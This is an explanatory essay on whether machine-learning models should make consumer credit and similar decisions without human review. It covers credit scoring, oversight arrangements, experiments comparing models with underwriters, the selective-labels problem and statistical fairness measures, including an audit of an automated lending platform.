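# Should Machine Learning Decide About Consumers Without Human Oversight?

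## Which consumer decisions are at issue, and what is handed to the machine?

Automated decision-making means using software to make decisions that people used to make case by case. Banks use it to grant and price loans, insurers to set premiums, landlords to screen tenants, and health insurers to rule on claims. Much of the newer software relies on machine learning, in which a computer derives a rule from past data instead of applying one that a person wrote. In many of these uses, no employee reviews the case before the firm sends its decision. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what the firm has handed over to the software. Consumer credit has a long, well-documented record, so a loan application is a useful example of how people and software divide the work.

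### One loan application

Suppose a woman applies online for a $10,000 loan. The form asks for her income, how long she has held her job and whether she rents or owns her home. The lender then buys her credit file from a credit-reporting agency, which collects borrowing records from lenders and sells them. According to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), the file lists a person's loans and cards with their balances, limits and late payments, as well as bankruptcies, debts in collection and recent enquiries by other lenders. It does not record race, religion or marital status. Files have gaps because lenders report to the agencies voluntarily. Each agency also has its own rules for matching a record to a person when the Social Security number is missing or wrong, and any mistake in the file affects every later step of the decision.

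Software next converts the form and the file into a set of characteristics, such as the share of her credit limits that she is using. A typical model of 2007 had eight to fifteen of them. Each range of each characteristic carries a number of points, and her score is the total. The points usually come from logistic regression, a statistical method that fits the logarithm of the odds of repayment:

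ln(chance of repayment ÷ chance of default) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here the x's are the characteristics and the b's are the weights that best fit past borrowers. If the right-hand side comes to 2.2 for this applicant, her odds of repaying are about nine to one, a default risk of 10%. To find the weights, the model's builders take a sample of borrowers, record what their files held on one date, and check who had fallen seriously behind on payments 18 to 24 months later. They need at least 1,500 defaulters, by a traditional rule of thumb. They then test the model on borrowers they left out of the fitting.

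The lender decides whether to lend by comparing the predicted risk with a cut-off. Suppose it earns $800 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $5,000 on one that defaults. At default risk p, it expects to gain 800(1 − p) and lose 5,000p, and the two are equal when p = 800/5,800, or about 14%. The applicant, at 10%, gets the loan. A lender that earned only $400 would break even at about 7% and turn her down. This calculation leaves out any harm a refusal does to her. Many lenders also use the score to set the interest rate, which rises in steps with predicted risk. The applicant then receives a notice with either an offer and its terms or a refusal, for which American law generally requires reasons.

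Scores of this kind separate groups well but predict much less reliably what one person will do. The Federal Reserve reproduced figures from Fair Isaac, the company behind the widely used FICO score, which runs from 300 to 850. About 40% of new accounts opened by people scoring below 520 later had serious repayment problems, compared with fewer than 1% of those opened by people scoring 760 or above. Most accounts in the lowest group therefore avoided serious problems. These borrowers had been accepted by a lender despite their scores, however, and the share with problems may well be higher among everyone with such scores. A lender that refuses the whole group avoids many losses but also turns away many people who would have repaid.

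### What people decide in advance

People made most of the choices that settled the woman's case, including what to predict, even if nobody looked at the case itself. Fair Isaac predicts serious delinquency on any account, but a bank can predict other things about the same customer. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter the US deposit insurer (FDIC) wrote for its bank examiners, describes scores for how much revenue a customer will bring in and how likely the customer is to close the account. The chapter's text dates from 2007. It observes that managers at banks that use revenue scores tend to raise rates and fees for customers who show higher risk or little loyalty, which is a very different use of a prediction from deciding who can afford a loan.

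A health-care case shows how much the choice of what to predict matters. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, discuss a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of software that picked patients for extra care. The developers had it predict health-care costs as a proxy for health needs. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick patients of other races, because of disparities in who seeks and receives care, so the software underestimated how much they would benefit. People usually blame a badly chosen proxy, but Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that the health system may simply have wanted to cut costs. Predicting costs would then have suited its goal, and the problem would be the goal itself. A reviewer checking patients one at a time would probably have missed either fault.

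People also choose the data, within legal limits, and set the cut-off and the price steps. They decide when to rebuild the model, typically every couple of years. These choices apply to every applicant at once. A firm or a regulator can therefore supervise at two levels. Human review means a person examines an individual case and has the power to change the outcome, before or after it takes effect. Institutional oversight means checking the system as a whole through prior justification, testing, audit and monitoring.

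### From loan officer to machine learning

Before credit scoring, a loan officer judged each application, often against a series of hurdles such as a maximum ratio of debt to income. An applicant who failed one hurdle might be rejected, whatever her other strengths. Scoring let strength in one area make up for weakness in another. It appeared in the late 1950s in the credit departments of large American stores and finance companies, and by the end of the 1970s most of the country's largest banks and card issuers used it. These early models used data on each lender's own customers. In the late 1980s vendors began to sell general-purpose scores built entirely from credit files, and in the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from lenders, recommended them for mortgages.

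Credit scoring derives its rule from what past borrowers went on to do, an approach that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call predictive optimization. Some other automation only puts existing written rules into code, and some trains a model to imitate people's past decisions. Machine learning changed how the credit scoring rule is fitted to the data, but not the task itself. Newer methods can pick up combinations of many more characteristics, but the lender often loses the short table of points that showed where a score came from.

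It is unclear how far lenders have moved to the newer methods. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from HIIG, a Berlin research institute for internet and society, describes procedures in Germany that still consist mainly of fixed if-then rules, with adaptive AI not yet in wide use. But IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries in which all but one of the banks used AI in credit and risk decisions. The survey counts any use of generative tools or traditional machine learning, at any point in the process, and two of the three organisations behind it, SAS and Microsoft, sell such software. Its figures on intentions are more informative. Among the banks, 76% expect autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031, and 63% of the leaders would accept a model they could not explain if it performed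 better.

### Consequential decisions

A film service may use much the same mathematics as a bank. If it recommends a dull film, the viewer turns it off and has lost a few minutes. A consequential decision, by contrast, grants, refuses or prices something important to a person, such as credit, housing, insurance or health care. What sets it apart is how much the person stands to lose and how hard it is to undo the loss. (Statutes draw the boundary in their own ways.)

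Mistakes in tenant screening can be serious and hard to undo. An applicant whom a landlord wrongly rejects loses the flat to the next person in line, and correcting the mistake a week later does not bring it back. A refusal of health cover can delay treatment, and a later payment cannot make up for the lost time. The harm is milder in car insurance. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a skilled driver who pays more because other owners of bright red sports cars have had more accidents. That driver loses money but can look for another insurer.

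A credit decision is harder to reverse than it seems, even though applicants can try other lenders. Enquiries by lenders stay on an American credit file for up to 24 months, and scoring models treat a run of them as a sign of risk, although they customarily merge enquiries for the same kind of loan within about two weeks. A second lender may also buy the same file with the same mistake in it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that competition would not excuse a private firm anyway, because when the stakes are high enough, the firm owes people a justification for how it treats them.

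### Who looks at the case

Firms combine people and software in several ways, which differ in what the person actually sees:

- Score as advice. A person decides, with the score as one piece of information among others.
- Approval of every output. The software proposes a decision and a person must sign it before it takes effect.
- Review by exception. The software settles the clear cases, and a person sees only those that it flags or that applicants appeal.
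- Monitoring of totals. Nobody looks at cases. Staff watch approval rates, defaults and complaints, and can change or stop the model.
- No check. The output stands, and nobody watches the totals either.

Guidance from the FDIC (2024) allows for card approval that is automated, judgmental or a mixture, and one bank may use several of these arrangements at once. The German banks that HIIG studied use a traffic-light system in which people review only the exceptions. The system immediately approves green applications and refuses red ones. It sends yellow ones to a risk analyst, who can consider things the rules handle badly, such as a drop in income during parental leave or property that could serve as security. American card issuers may have a similar grey area if they use two scores, each with its own cut-off, because an applicant who passes one and fails the other needs further consideration.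 The FDIC advises these issuers to track past losses for each combination of scores and adjust the cut-offs accordingly, which would let a rule decide these cases too.

Published figures on automation need careful reading. The American lending platform Upstart (2025) reported that 91% of its loans in the third quarter of 2025 were fully automated. This percentage covers only loans that were made, and "fully automated" means only that Upstart itself required no human involvement. Upstart's conversion rate implies that its 428,056 loans came from about 2.1 million enquiries. The 91% figure leaves out the other 1.6 million or so, which include refusals and people who walked away from an offer. A year later, Upstart (2026) reported a similar share, more than 90%, on a record 574,089 loans.

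In Britain, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of firms used AI. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reported from the same survey that only one use in 50 involved fully autonomous decisions. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that in the 2026 survey, 80% of the firms that answered in full had deployed agents, software that carries out tasks in several steps, but only 2% gave agents broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected to let agents take actions such as approving customer outcomes, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). These figures do not contradict Upstart's, because a scoring model counts as one use even if it settles a million applications, and the questions about agents do not measure the ordinary scoring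 that lenders automated decades ago.

Some firms would like to rely less on reviewing individual cases. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants wanted more weight on testing systems and monitoring their outcomes. But an arrangement meant to rely on monitoring totals is closer to no check if that monitoring does not work. Lewis Silkin notes that British firms report checks before launch much more often than checks afterwards, and in the survey that IT-Online describes, only 19% of banks monitored in real time for drift, the loss of accuracy as conditions change.

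The line between "assisted" and "automated" decisions is just as easy to blur. Suppose a reviewer signs 1,000 proposed decisions and changes two. The other 998 applicants get what they would have got with no reviewer. The reviewer may have approved those decisions without checking them properly, or the model may be accurate and the cases easy. The review is meaningful only if the reviewer has the time, information and authority to override the model, and does so when a case calls for it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, is one reason to doubt that this happens. A decision is solely automated if it takes effect without any person having real influence on the result, even if people take part in the process. Front-desk staff in the German banks talk to the customer and can see the score, but they have no say in the decision when the score is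 clearly green or red.

### The dispute over delegation

One argument for delegating these decisions is consistency. Loan officers rely on their own experience, so two of them may weigh the same facts differently, while a scoring system treats identical files identically. The FDIC tells its examiners that well-designed models are usually more reliable than judgmental methods, though never perfectly right. Models also lower costs, which can benefit borrowers as well as banks. Running a model on a few million cases costs little more than running it on a few hundred, and the Federal Reserve thought that mass lending in small amounts, at 2007 rates, would probably have been impossible otherwise. It wrote that the savings "are generally believed" to have widened access to credit and increased competition, which is a weaker claim than a measured effect. On this view, mandatory human review slows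 decisions, makes small loans less worthwhile and brings back inconsistency. Using prediction also forces a firm to state its goal, which committees that write rules by hand often fail to do.

Opponents reply that the savings do not make up for what consumers lose. An applicant could tell a loan officer that her file contained a mistake, but a web form may have no field for it. The Federal Reserve conceded that manual underwriting offers a chance to catch errors that scoring does not. Software also cannot take account of facts that its designers did not foresee. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite a home-care assessment in which the assessor recorded no foot problems because the person was an amputee. Defenders sometimes say that human minds are black boxes too, and opponents answer that this is why institutions came to demand reasons and allow challenges. They add that automation can remove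 those protections and leave nobody who will answer for the result. A faulty model can also harm more people than one careless officer, because it repeats its mistake on every applicant who fits the pattern until somebody notices. This can happen without machine learning. Over some twenty years, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud because of a flawed conventional computer system.

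## Do machines make these decisions more accurately than people?

Supporters of automated lending argue that models judge risk better than loan officers do. This is hard to test because lenders often send the clear cases to software and the difficult ones to staff. A lower default rate on automated loans may only mean that the software had easier applicants. For a fair comparison, people and software must decide on similar applications. One large American car lender made that possible.

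### The auto-lending experiment

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studied one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States. In 2013 the lender launched an automated system for underwriting, which means assessing a loan's risk and setting its terms. It assigned each application at random, with even odds, to either the system or its staff. About 2 million applications came from some 4,000 dealerships in 40 states, and about 140,000 became loans.

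Human underwriters followed written guidelines that sorted borrowers into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. The machine was a simple equation that combined credit score, income and other risk factors using weights from a regression, as Jansen and colleagues explain in their appendix. This is close to the credit scoring of earlier decades, so the results do not depend on recent advances in machine learning.

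Loans that people underwrote earned a profit of 26.4% of the amount lent. The machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a relative increase of 10.2%. They were also 1.6 points less likely to default, a relative decrease of 6.8%, in a portfolio where nearly a quarter of loans defaulted. The machine made about 49% of the loans, so lending far less cannot alone explain its lower default rate. Many loans were still running when the data ended, so Jansen and colleagues had to estimate what those would earn. Among loans whose full term had passed, the machine's profit was still 2.5 points higher.

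Jansen and colleagues also found that the machine's loans carried interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher on average, in a portfolio with an average rate of about 18.9%. On a five-year loan of $15,000, that adds roughly $220 in interest. Part of the gap arose because the machine and the human underwriters financed different borrowers and cars, but 0.29 points remain after adjusting for those differences. The extra interest raises the lender's profit at the borrower's expense. Fewer defaults do help borrowers, since someone who defaults can lose the car and a clean credit record. But an applicant whom both would have approved would probably have got a lower rate from the human underwriter.

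### Why the underwriters did worse

*Rise of the Machines* offers two explanations: the staff had incentives that conflicted with the lender's interests, and people have a limited capacity to analyse complicated cases.

The evidence on incentives comes from a rule about loan size. Lenders compete for each car loan by sending bids to the dealer. For high-risk borrowers, this lender restricted loans above 125% of the car's value, or $12,500 on a $10,000 car, and required a higher interest rate on them, which made its bid less attractive. Indarte (2021), in comments on the experiment also titled *Rise of the Machines*, notes that underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay linked to how their loans performed. Underwriters who wanted to win deals therefore had a reason to favour risky borrowers whose loans fell just below the threshold, where they could still offer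 a lower rate.

The loan data fit this account. Just below the 125% line, people approved borrowers with weaker credit scores, more debt and more past bankruptcies than they did slightly further from it. They also set interest rates further below the machine's than usual. The machine's profit advantage grew to 7.5 percentage points just below the line, and its advantage in defaults within 36 months was 8 points larger than on loans slightly further away.

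Jansen and colleagues used more than 15 years of older loans to work out which kinds were hardest to predict. The machine's lead over people grew as loans became harder to predict, although people might be expected to do best on the hardest loans because they can interpret a thin credit file or an irregular income. The lead was 5.3 points among borrowers with low credit scores and high debts relative to income. The published abstract describes performance on simple, low-risk loans as similar, but the appendix still shows the machine 2.6 points ahead among borrowers with the highest scores and lowest debts.

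Indarte points out that complicated loans may also be easier to manipulate, so the complexity result could be another effect of incentives. One way to test this would be to check whether underwriters bunched complex loans below the 125% line more often than simple ones. The answer matters because a lender could fix bad incentives by changing how it pays its staff, but that would not enable a person to weigh dozens of variables at once.

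### What a person can add

Lenders distinguish hard information, which they can record and verify, from soft information, which they pick up by dealing with the borrower. For example, a bank statement is hard information, while a convincing explanation for a sudden drop in income is soft.

Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, studied more than 30,000 loans that a Chinese lender made to small businesses from 2011 to 2015. The lender assigned borrowers to loan officers at random. An officer read the borrower's file, could phone the borrower with questions, and chose how much to lend. The interest rate was almost the same for everyone. Liu trained a machine learning model on all the recorded information that the officers had seen.

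The model made much better use of the information in borrowers' files than the loan officers did. Using loans held back from training, Liu calculated that reallocating larger loans to the borrowers most likely to repay would have raised profit by at least 38%. Each officer relied on between 25 and 56 variables, although 147 had strong predictive power. Officers also overreacted to bad figures that stood out in the accounts and lent those borrowers too little.

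The officers did have information that the model lacked. Liu fitted a separate model to each officer's decisions and treated the part that the file could not explain as soft information. This part strongly predicted how the loans turned out. Focusing on striking figures misled officers, but it also prompted them to find out more.

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a randomised experiment on human discretion, also in business credit. It covered 428 firms that sell to other businesses and let them pay later. The firms used a service whose machine learning model recommended a credit limit for each customer. Half of the firms, chosen at random, received a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit. Their customers' payments and credit scores later improved more than those of the other firms' customers.

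The improvement in credit risk came only from customers that were private companies with no public accounts and no social media presence. For other customers, the slider made no detectable difference to risk. When suppliers were competing for a customer, those with the slider took on worse risks but won more orders. They may have accepted the extra risk deliberately, since suppliers care about sales as well as late payments, and the model predicted only late payments.

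Neither study covers consumers, and the results may not carry over. Large lenders already hold a lot of hard information about most consumers, and someone who applies online may never speak to an employee. In the car experiment, a dealer stood between the underwriter and the borrower. A reviewer who only rereads the file is doing the part of the job that Liu's officers did worst. Discretion seems more likely to help if the reviewer can find out something new, for instance by asking the applicant about it. (Whether reviewers catch a model's mistakes in practice is a separate question, with its own experiments.)

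### When the world departs from the training data

The car experiment took place in fairly stable economic conditions. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) is a study of what happened to American car loans when the pandemic began. Lenders that sell bonds backed by car loans must report whether a person or a system underwrote each loan. Capital One and Ford Credit automate almost all of their underwriting, Nissan's finance company underwrites more than half of its loans manually, and Fifth Third Bank uses only people.

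These lenders did not choose at random which applications to decide automatically, so Khoei compared about 180,000 loans near credit scores at which the chance of an automated decision rises sharply. Those scores are 720 at Nissan and 660 and 700 at Volkswagen's finance company. Borrowers just above and just below each score are otherwise much alike.

Before the pandemic, automated and manual loans performed about equally well. This is roughly what we would expect from the car experiment, because the cutoffs are at fairly high credit scores, where the machine's advantage was smaller. Among loans made after the pandemic began, automated ones were more likely to default than manual ones, by 3.6 percentage points within 12 months, 9.1 within 24 and 14.3 within 36.

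The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Only 2.7% of loans in the sample defaulted within 36 months, so a gap of 14.3 points is surprisingly large. Crossing a line raised the chance of automation by only about 8.5 points, and the estimate attributes the whole change in defaults at the line to the small group of borrowers this affected. In Khoei's broader comparison, defaults within 36 months rose by 2.6 points at lenders that automated everything, relative to lenders that used both methods. The increase was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the car's value. The two groups of lenders also differ in other ways, but both comparisons found more defaults with automation.

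A scoring model uses data on past borrowers to estimate the probability that an applicant with a given file will default. The estimate can be wrong even when everything in the file is correct, because applicants with the same file may now default at a different rate. During the pandemic, American relief programmes let borrowers postpone payments, and government transfers put money in their accounts. Credit scores rose as a result, although many people's underlying finances had not improved, so a score of 720 no longer indicated the same risk of default as it had in the training data.

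Khoei argues that human underwriters discounted these inflated scores and anticipated layoffs in the industries that the pandemic hit hardest. Consistent with this, people made smaller loans than the automated systems did, over shorter periods and for a smaller share of the car's value, but the data do not record their reasons. Interest rates on automated loans also rose relative to those on manual loans, which may have caused some of the extra defaults.

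Lenders could not retrain their models until they saw which of the new borrowers repaid. The gap in defaults narrowed over the next few years, probably because lenders updated the models with this data. Lenders that used both models and human underwriters shifted only about 2.6% of all loans to the underwriters. The underwriters were already busy, and new ones take a long time to train. A lender that wants human judgment in a crisis therefore has to pay for enough underwriters in normal years.

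Model drift of this kind can also make models too strict. In *Macroeconomic Parameter Instability in Auto Loan Loss Models*, Fritsch and Prescott (2026) studied car loans from 2000 to 2025. They found that the effect of rising unemployment on the chance of default shrank in both the global financial crisis and the Covid recession. A model fitted before either recession would therefore tend to overestimate how much job losses increase defaults, and a lender that relied on it to approve loans could refuse people who would have kept paying.

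Drift can also lead lenders to stop lending. In *Models behaving badly*, Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025) followed an online marketplace for small-business loans in March 2020. Applications more than doubled at their peak, and the applicants' credit quality improved. Lenders at first kept their terms almost unchanged. Then many left the platform, and the number of offers fell to less than a tenth of its peak. Traditional banks, which also use soft information, kept lending. This evidence is again from business credit, but it shows that an unreliable model can harm borrowers even if it never approves a bad loan.

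### The refusals that nobody can check

Lenders face a more basic problem in measuring accuracy, even in a stable economy. A lender finds out when someone it approved defaults, but it usually never learns that someone it refused would have repaid, because there is no loan to repay. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem because past decisions determine which outcomes, or "labels", appear in the data.

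D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made very small loans. When the model would have refused a loan that the loan officers approved, the company could check the model's judgment by seeing whether the borrower repaid. It could not do this when the model would have approved someone the officers refused, because no loan had been made.

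In a hypothetical example, loan officers review 1,000 applications and approve 600, and 60 of those loans default. The lender then runs a new model on the same applications to see which ones it would have approved.

| | Model would approve | Model would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Officers approved | 500 people, 40 defaulted | 100 people, 20 defaulted |
| Officers refused | 100 people, outcome unknown | 300 people, outcome unknown |

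The officers' default rate was 10%. The model would also have approved 600 people, including 500 whom the officers approved and 100 whom they rejected. The model's default rate would be about 7% (40 in 600) if those 100 had all repaid, and about 23% (140 in 600) if they had all defaulted, so the lender cannot tell from its records whether the model is better or worse than the officers. A lender that looks only at the applicants its officers approved will see that the model avoids 20 defaults, and may conclude that the model is clearly better.

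The same reasoning works for any weighting of the two mistakes. Suppose a default has a weight of 1 and a wrongful refusal, meaning the refusal of someone who would have repaid, has a weight of ℓ. Each person whom the officers refused and the model would approve either adds a default, which raises the weighted total by 1, or corrects a wrongful refusal, which lowers it by ℓ. So the uncertainty about which is better spans (1 + ℓ) times the share of applicants in that group, which is 10% here. The more a society cares about wrongful refusals, the harder it is to tell from the lender's records whether the officers or the model decide better. D'Amour adds that defaults, which the lender can see, hurt the lender, while wrongful refusals, which it cannot see, hurt the applicant.

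Lenders often ignore the problem. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) describe the "known good-bad" approach, in which a lender trains and tests its model only on the people it accepted, as if they were the whole population. They warn that this can be highly misleading, especially for comparisons between groups. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresented how accurate lending models were for all applicants.

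*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data that lenders rarely collect. Monedo, an online lender, approved 1,967 applications in Spain at random, including some that it would normally have refused. Of these loans, 66% went bad, meaning that the borrower fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the loans that Monedo approved in its usual way. Including applicants whom Monedo would normally refuse cannot explain the whole difference. The main dataset has 39,579 accepted and 18,047 refused applications, so even if every refused applicant had defaulted, only 58% of all the loans would have gone bad. The random sample must have come from a riskier mix of applicants. A simulation with every outcome known gives cleaner evidence. Tests on accepted borrowers suggested that about 1.4% of the loans a model approved would go bad, but the true figure was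 about 21%.

A common remedy is reject inference, in which the lender estimates how refused applicants would have behaved and adds them to the training data. In the simulation, a new version of this method recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy the model had lost. Kozodoi and colleagues had more success correcting the estimates of a model's performance than correcting the model itself. Their results suggest that a lender could increase its profit by about 8% by using the corrected estimates to decide how many applicants to accept.

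Estimates for refused applicants are harder to trust if an officer refused them for reasons that are not in the file. An applicant who sounded evasive on the phone may differ from an approved applicant with identical records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives limits for this case on how well a model could do compared with people, but not a single answer. Its exact results assume that approval depended only on recorded facts and randomness, and that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. Lenders often violate one of these assumptions, because loan officers act on things they never write down or because a strict score cut-off gives people below it no chance of approval.

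In a randomised trial, a lender could divide applicants at random between two ways of deciding. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would repay, so the method that produces more repaid loans has wrongly refused fewer people. D'Amour explains a general version of this result, by Ben-Michael and colleagues, for comparing decisions people make with and without a model's help.

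The car experiment comes close to such a trial, but only about 7% of its applications became loans. The other 93% include both people the lender refused and people who accepted a rival lender's bid, so the number of loans doesn't show how many people were refused. The experiment is good evidence that the machine made better loans for the lender, but it doesn't show whether the machine or the underwriters turned away more people who would have repaid.

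To find out whether the people it refuses would have repaid, a lender could approve a small random sample of them. This costs money, and it can hurt borrowers too. About 1,300 of Monedo's 1,967 random loans went bad, leaving those borrowers behind on their debts.

### What accuracy can justify

The evidence supports letting a model, instead of an underwriter, weigh the recorded facts of an ordinary loan application in a stable economy. It is weaker for unusual applicants about whom a person could learn more, and weaker still when the economy has just changed. The model's advantage might also have been smaller if the underwriters had had better incentives than $41 a contract.

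A model can be more accurate than people and still be wrong about many individuals. Jansen and colleagues combined three statistical methods to estimate the profit on unfinished loans, and trained them on more than 15 years of the lender's records. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the combined model would rank the defaulter as riskier about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

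An accurate prediction also does not determine what the lender should do with it. The lender could offer reliable borrowers cheaper loans or, like the banks with revenue scores, raise rates for customers who show little loyalty. Both would be successes if measured by profit. If an applicant's file contains a stranger's unpaid debt, the model may correctly estimate the risk of lending to someone with that record but misjudge the applicant.

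## What can statistical measures of fairness establish?

A model that is accurate on average can still make more mistakes about some groups than about others. Computational fairness is fairness defined as a measurable property of a model's outputs across groups or individuals. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to measure it, and three matter most in lending. A lender usually cannot satisfy all three at once.

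### Three measures and the conflict between them

Suppose a lender refuses everyone whom its model predicts will default and approves everyone else. Statisticians call a prediction of default a "positive", even though it is bad for the applicant. Let D = 1 if the model predicts default and D = 0 if it does not. Let Y = 1 if the applicant would in fact default and Y = 0 if the applicant would repay. Let G be the applicant's group. Then P(D = 0 | G = a) is the share of group a whom the lender approves.

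- Equal approval rates. The lender approves the same share of each group: P(D = 0 | G = a) = P(D = 0 | G = b).
- Equal error rates. The false positive rate, FPR = P(D = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of good borrowers whom the lender refuses. The false negative rate, FNR = P(D = 0 | Y = 1), is the share of defaulters whom it approves. Each rate must be the same in both groups.
- Calibration. Among people with a predicted risk of, say, 10%, about 10% do default, in every group. If S is the predicted risk, P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b) = s.

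Calibration is a property of the risk score. Once the lender has used the score to approve or refuse applicants, the nearest equivalent is the positive predictive value, PPV = P(Y = 1 | D = 1), the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted. If the PPV is the same in both groups, a refusal is equally likely to be right in both.

An identity links these quantities. If p is the share of a group who would default, then:

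FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The first term, p/(1 − p), is the number of defaulters in the group per good borrower. The last term, 1 − FNR, is the share of those defaulters whom the lender refuses. The middle term is the number of good borrowers the lender refuses per defaulter it refuses. Their product is the share of good borrowers whom the lender refuses.

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 applicants have default rates of 10% and 20%. The model has a PPV of 50% and an FNR of 40% in both groups.

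| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 100 | 200 |
| Would repay | 900 | 800 |
| Defaulters refused | 60 | 120 |
| Good borrowers refused | 60 | 120 |
| Share of good borrowers refused | 6.7% | 15% |
| Share of all applicants approved | 88% | 76% |

The model refuses the same share of defaulters in each group, and half of the people it refuses in each group would default. But a borrower in group B who would repay is more than twice as likely to be refused as one in group A.

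The lender could remove that difference, but only by creating another. It could relax its standard for group B until it refused only about 53 good borrowers and 53 defaulters. It would then wrongly refuse 6.7% of good borrowers in each group, but approve 73% of group B's defaulters, compared with 40% of group A's. To equalise approval rates instead, it could accept half of the 240 people it now refuses in group B. If it chose them at random, about 60 of those 120 would default.

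A more accurate model narrows the gap but doesn't close it. At a PPV of 80%, the model would wrongly refuse 1.7% of good borrowers in group A and 3.8% in group B. The two groups can have the same PPV and the same rates of both kinds of error only if they default at the same rate or the model never refuses a good borrower.

Using human judgment does not avoid the problem. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), from the Computing Community Consortium, an American research body, credits results of this kind to Alexandra Chouldechova and to Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. It points out that these results apply to any decision process, including an entirely human one. A bank that went back to loan officers would face the same conflict but would find it harder to measure.

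Someone therefore has to choose between the measures, and statistics cannot settle the choice. A reliable borrower in group B can object that the lender is more likely to refuse her than an equally reliable borrower in group A. The lender can answer that its refusals are right equally often in both groups. Both are correct about the facts, but they disagree about which inequality matters more. The answer depends on how bad a wrongful refusal is compared with an unpaid loan, and on who should bear the harm from each.

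Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, describes a well-known dispute in criminal justice that had the same structure. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had flagged Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as White ones. But the tool met other fairness criteria, such as calibration. Academics debated for years which of these facts mattered.

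Lenders rarely learn which of the people they refused would have repaid, so approval rates are the easiest of these measures to monitor, though not necessarily the most important.

### An audit of a fully automated lender

Another approach is to check whether, on the loans a lender made, each group paid a fair price for its risk. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, did this for a large American online platform whose software approves and prices personal loans with no human intervention. They had repayment records for 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, along with every variable the platform used to estimate risk. American law bars lenders from asking about race or gender for such loans, so the platform estimated both, mainly from people's names.

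A higher default rate among one group's borrowers does not prove that the lender held that group to a lower standard, even if the lender measures risk perfectly. Suppose it lends to everyone whose risk of default is below 10%. In one group, half of the approved borrowers have a risk of 2% and half have a risk of 8%, so 5% default. In another group, a quarter have a risk of 2% and three quarters have a risk of 8%, so 6.5% default. The rates differ despite the shared cut-off because they average over all approved borrowers, not just those at the margin, close to 10%. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality.

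The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing profits across groups instead. A lender that prices loans accurately charges riskier borrowers more, and the extra interest makes up for the extra defaults. Its returns on loans should be about the same for every group, even if the groups differ in risk. If one group's loans are more profitable, the lender has probably charged that group too much for its risk. This reasoning assumes that lenders compete and don't demand an extra reward for taking risks.

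Coots and colleagues measured profit by the annual internal rate of return, the interest rate at which the discounted value of all repayments equals the amount lent. The platform earned 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men. Relative to their risk, Black borrowers therefore paid less than the other three groups, and women paid more than men.

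The platform demanded higher returns on riskier loans, so the assumption about risk does not hold exactly. But this cannot explain the gaps, because the platform was not deliberately accepting lower returns from Black borrowers and men. Its target returns for them were among the highest. Differences in how much groups shop around and hold out for good offers do not seem to explain the gaps either. Similar gaps remained when Coots and colleagues estimated what the returns would have been if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first requested.

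The most likely cause is miscalibration. The platform would not share its risk score, so Coots and colleagues built their own model from the same variables, leaving out race and gender. It clearly underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. The platform's prices suggest that its model had the same faults, because at any interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. Coots and colleagues could not determine why. One possibility is that people with identical finances differ in how much help they can get from family and friends in a bad month, which credit files do not record.

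Adding race and gender to the model corrected the miscalibration. Approvals would then fall by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and 0.5 points for men, and rise by 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men. But American fair lending law forbids this correction because it bases decisions on race and gender, which lawyers call disparate treatment. Leaving the prices uncorrected may also be unlawful. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, whose scope is now in dispute, a neutral practice can be illegal if it disadvantages a protected group for reasons unrelated to creditworthiness.

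The lender would have had almost no warning from the model's overall accuracy. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the model ranked the defaulter as riskier 66.5% of the time without data on race and gender, and 66.7% with it.

The correction also shows the conflict between fairness measures in a real business. It would make prices match risk more closely but lower approvals for Black applicants. If the platform already approved them less often than other applicants, the correction would move it further from equal approval rates.

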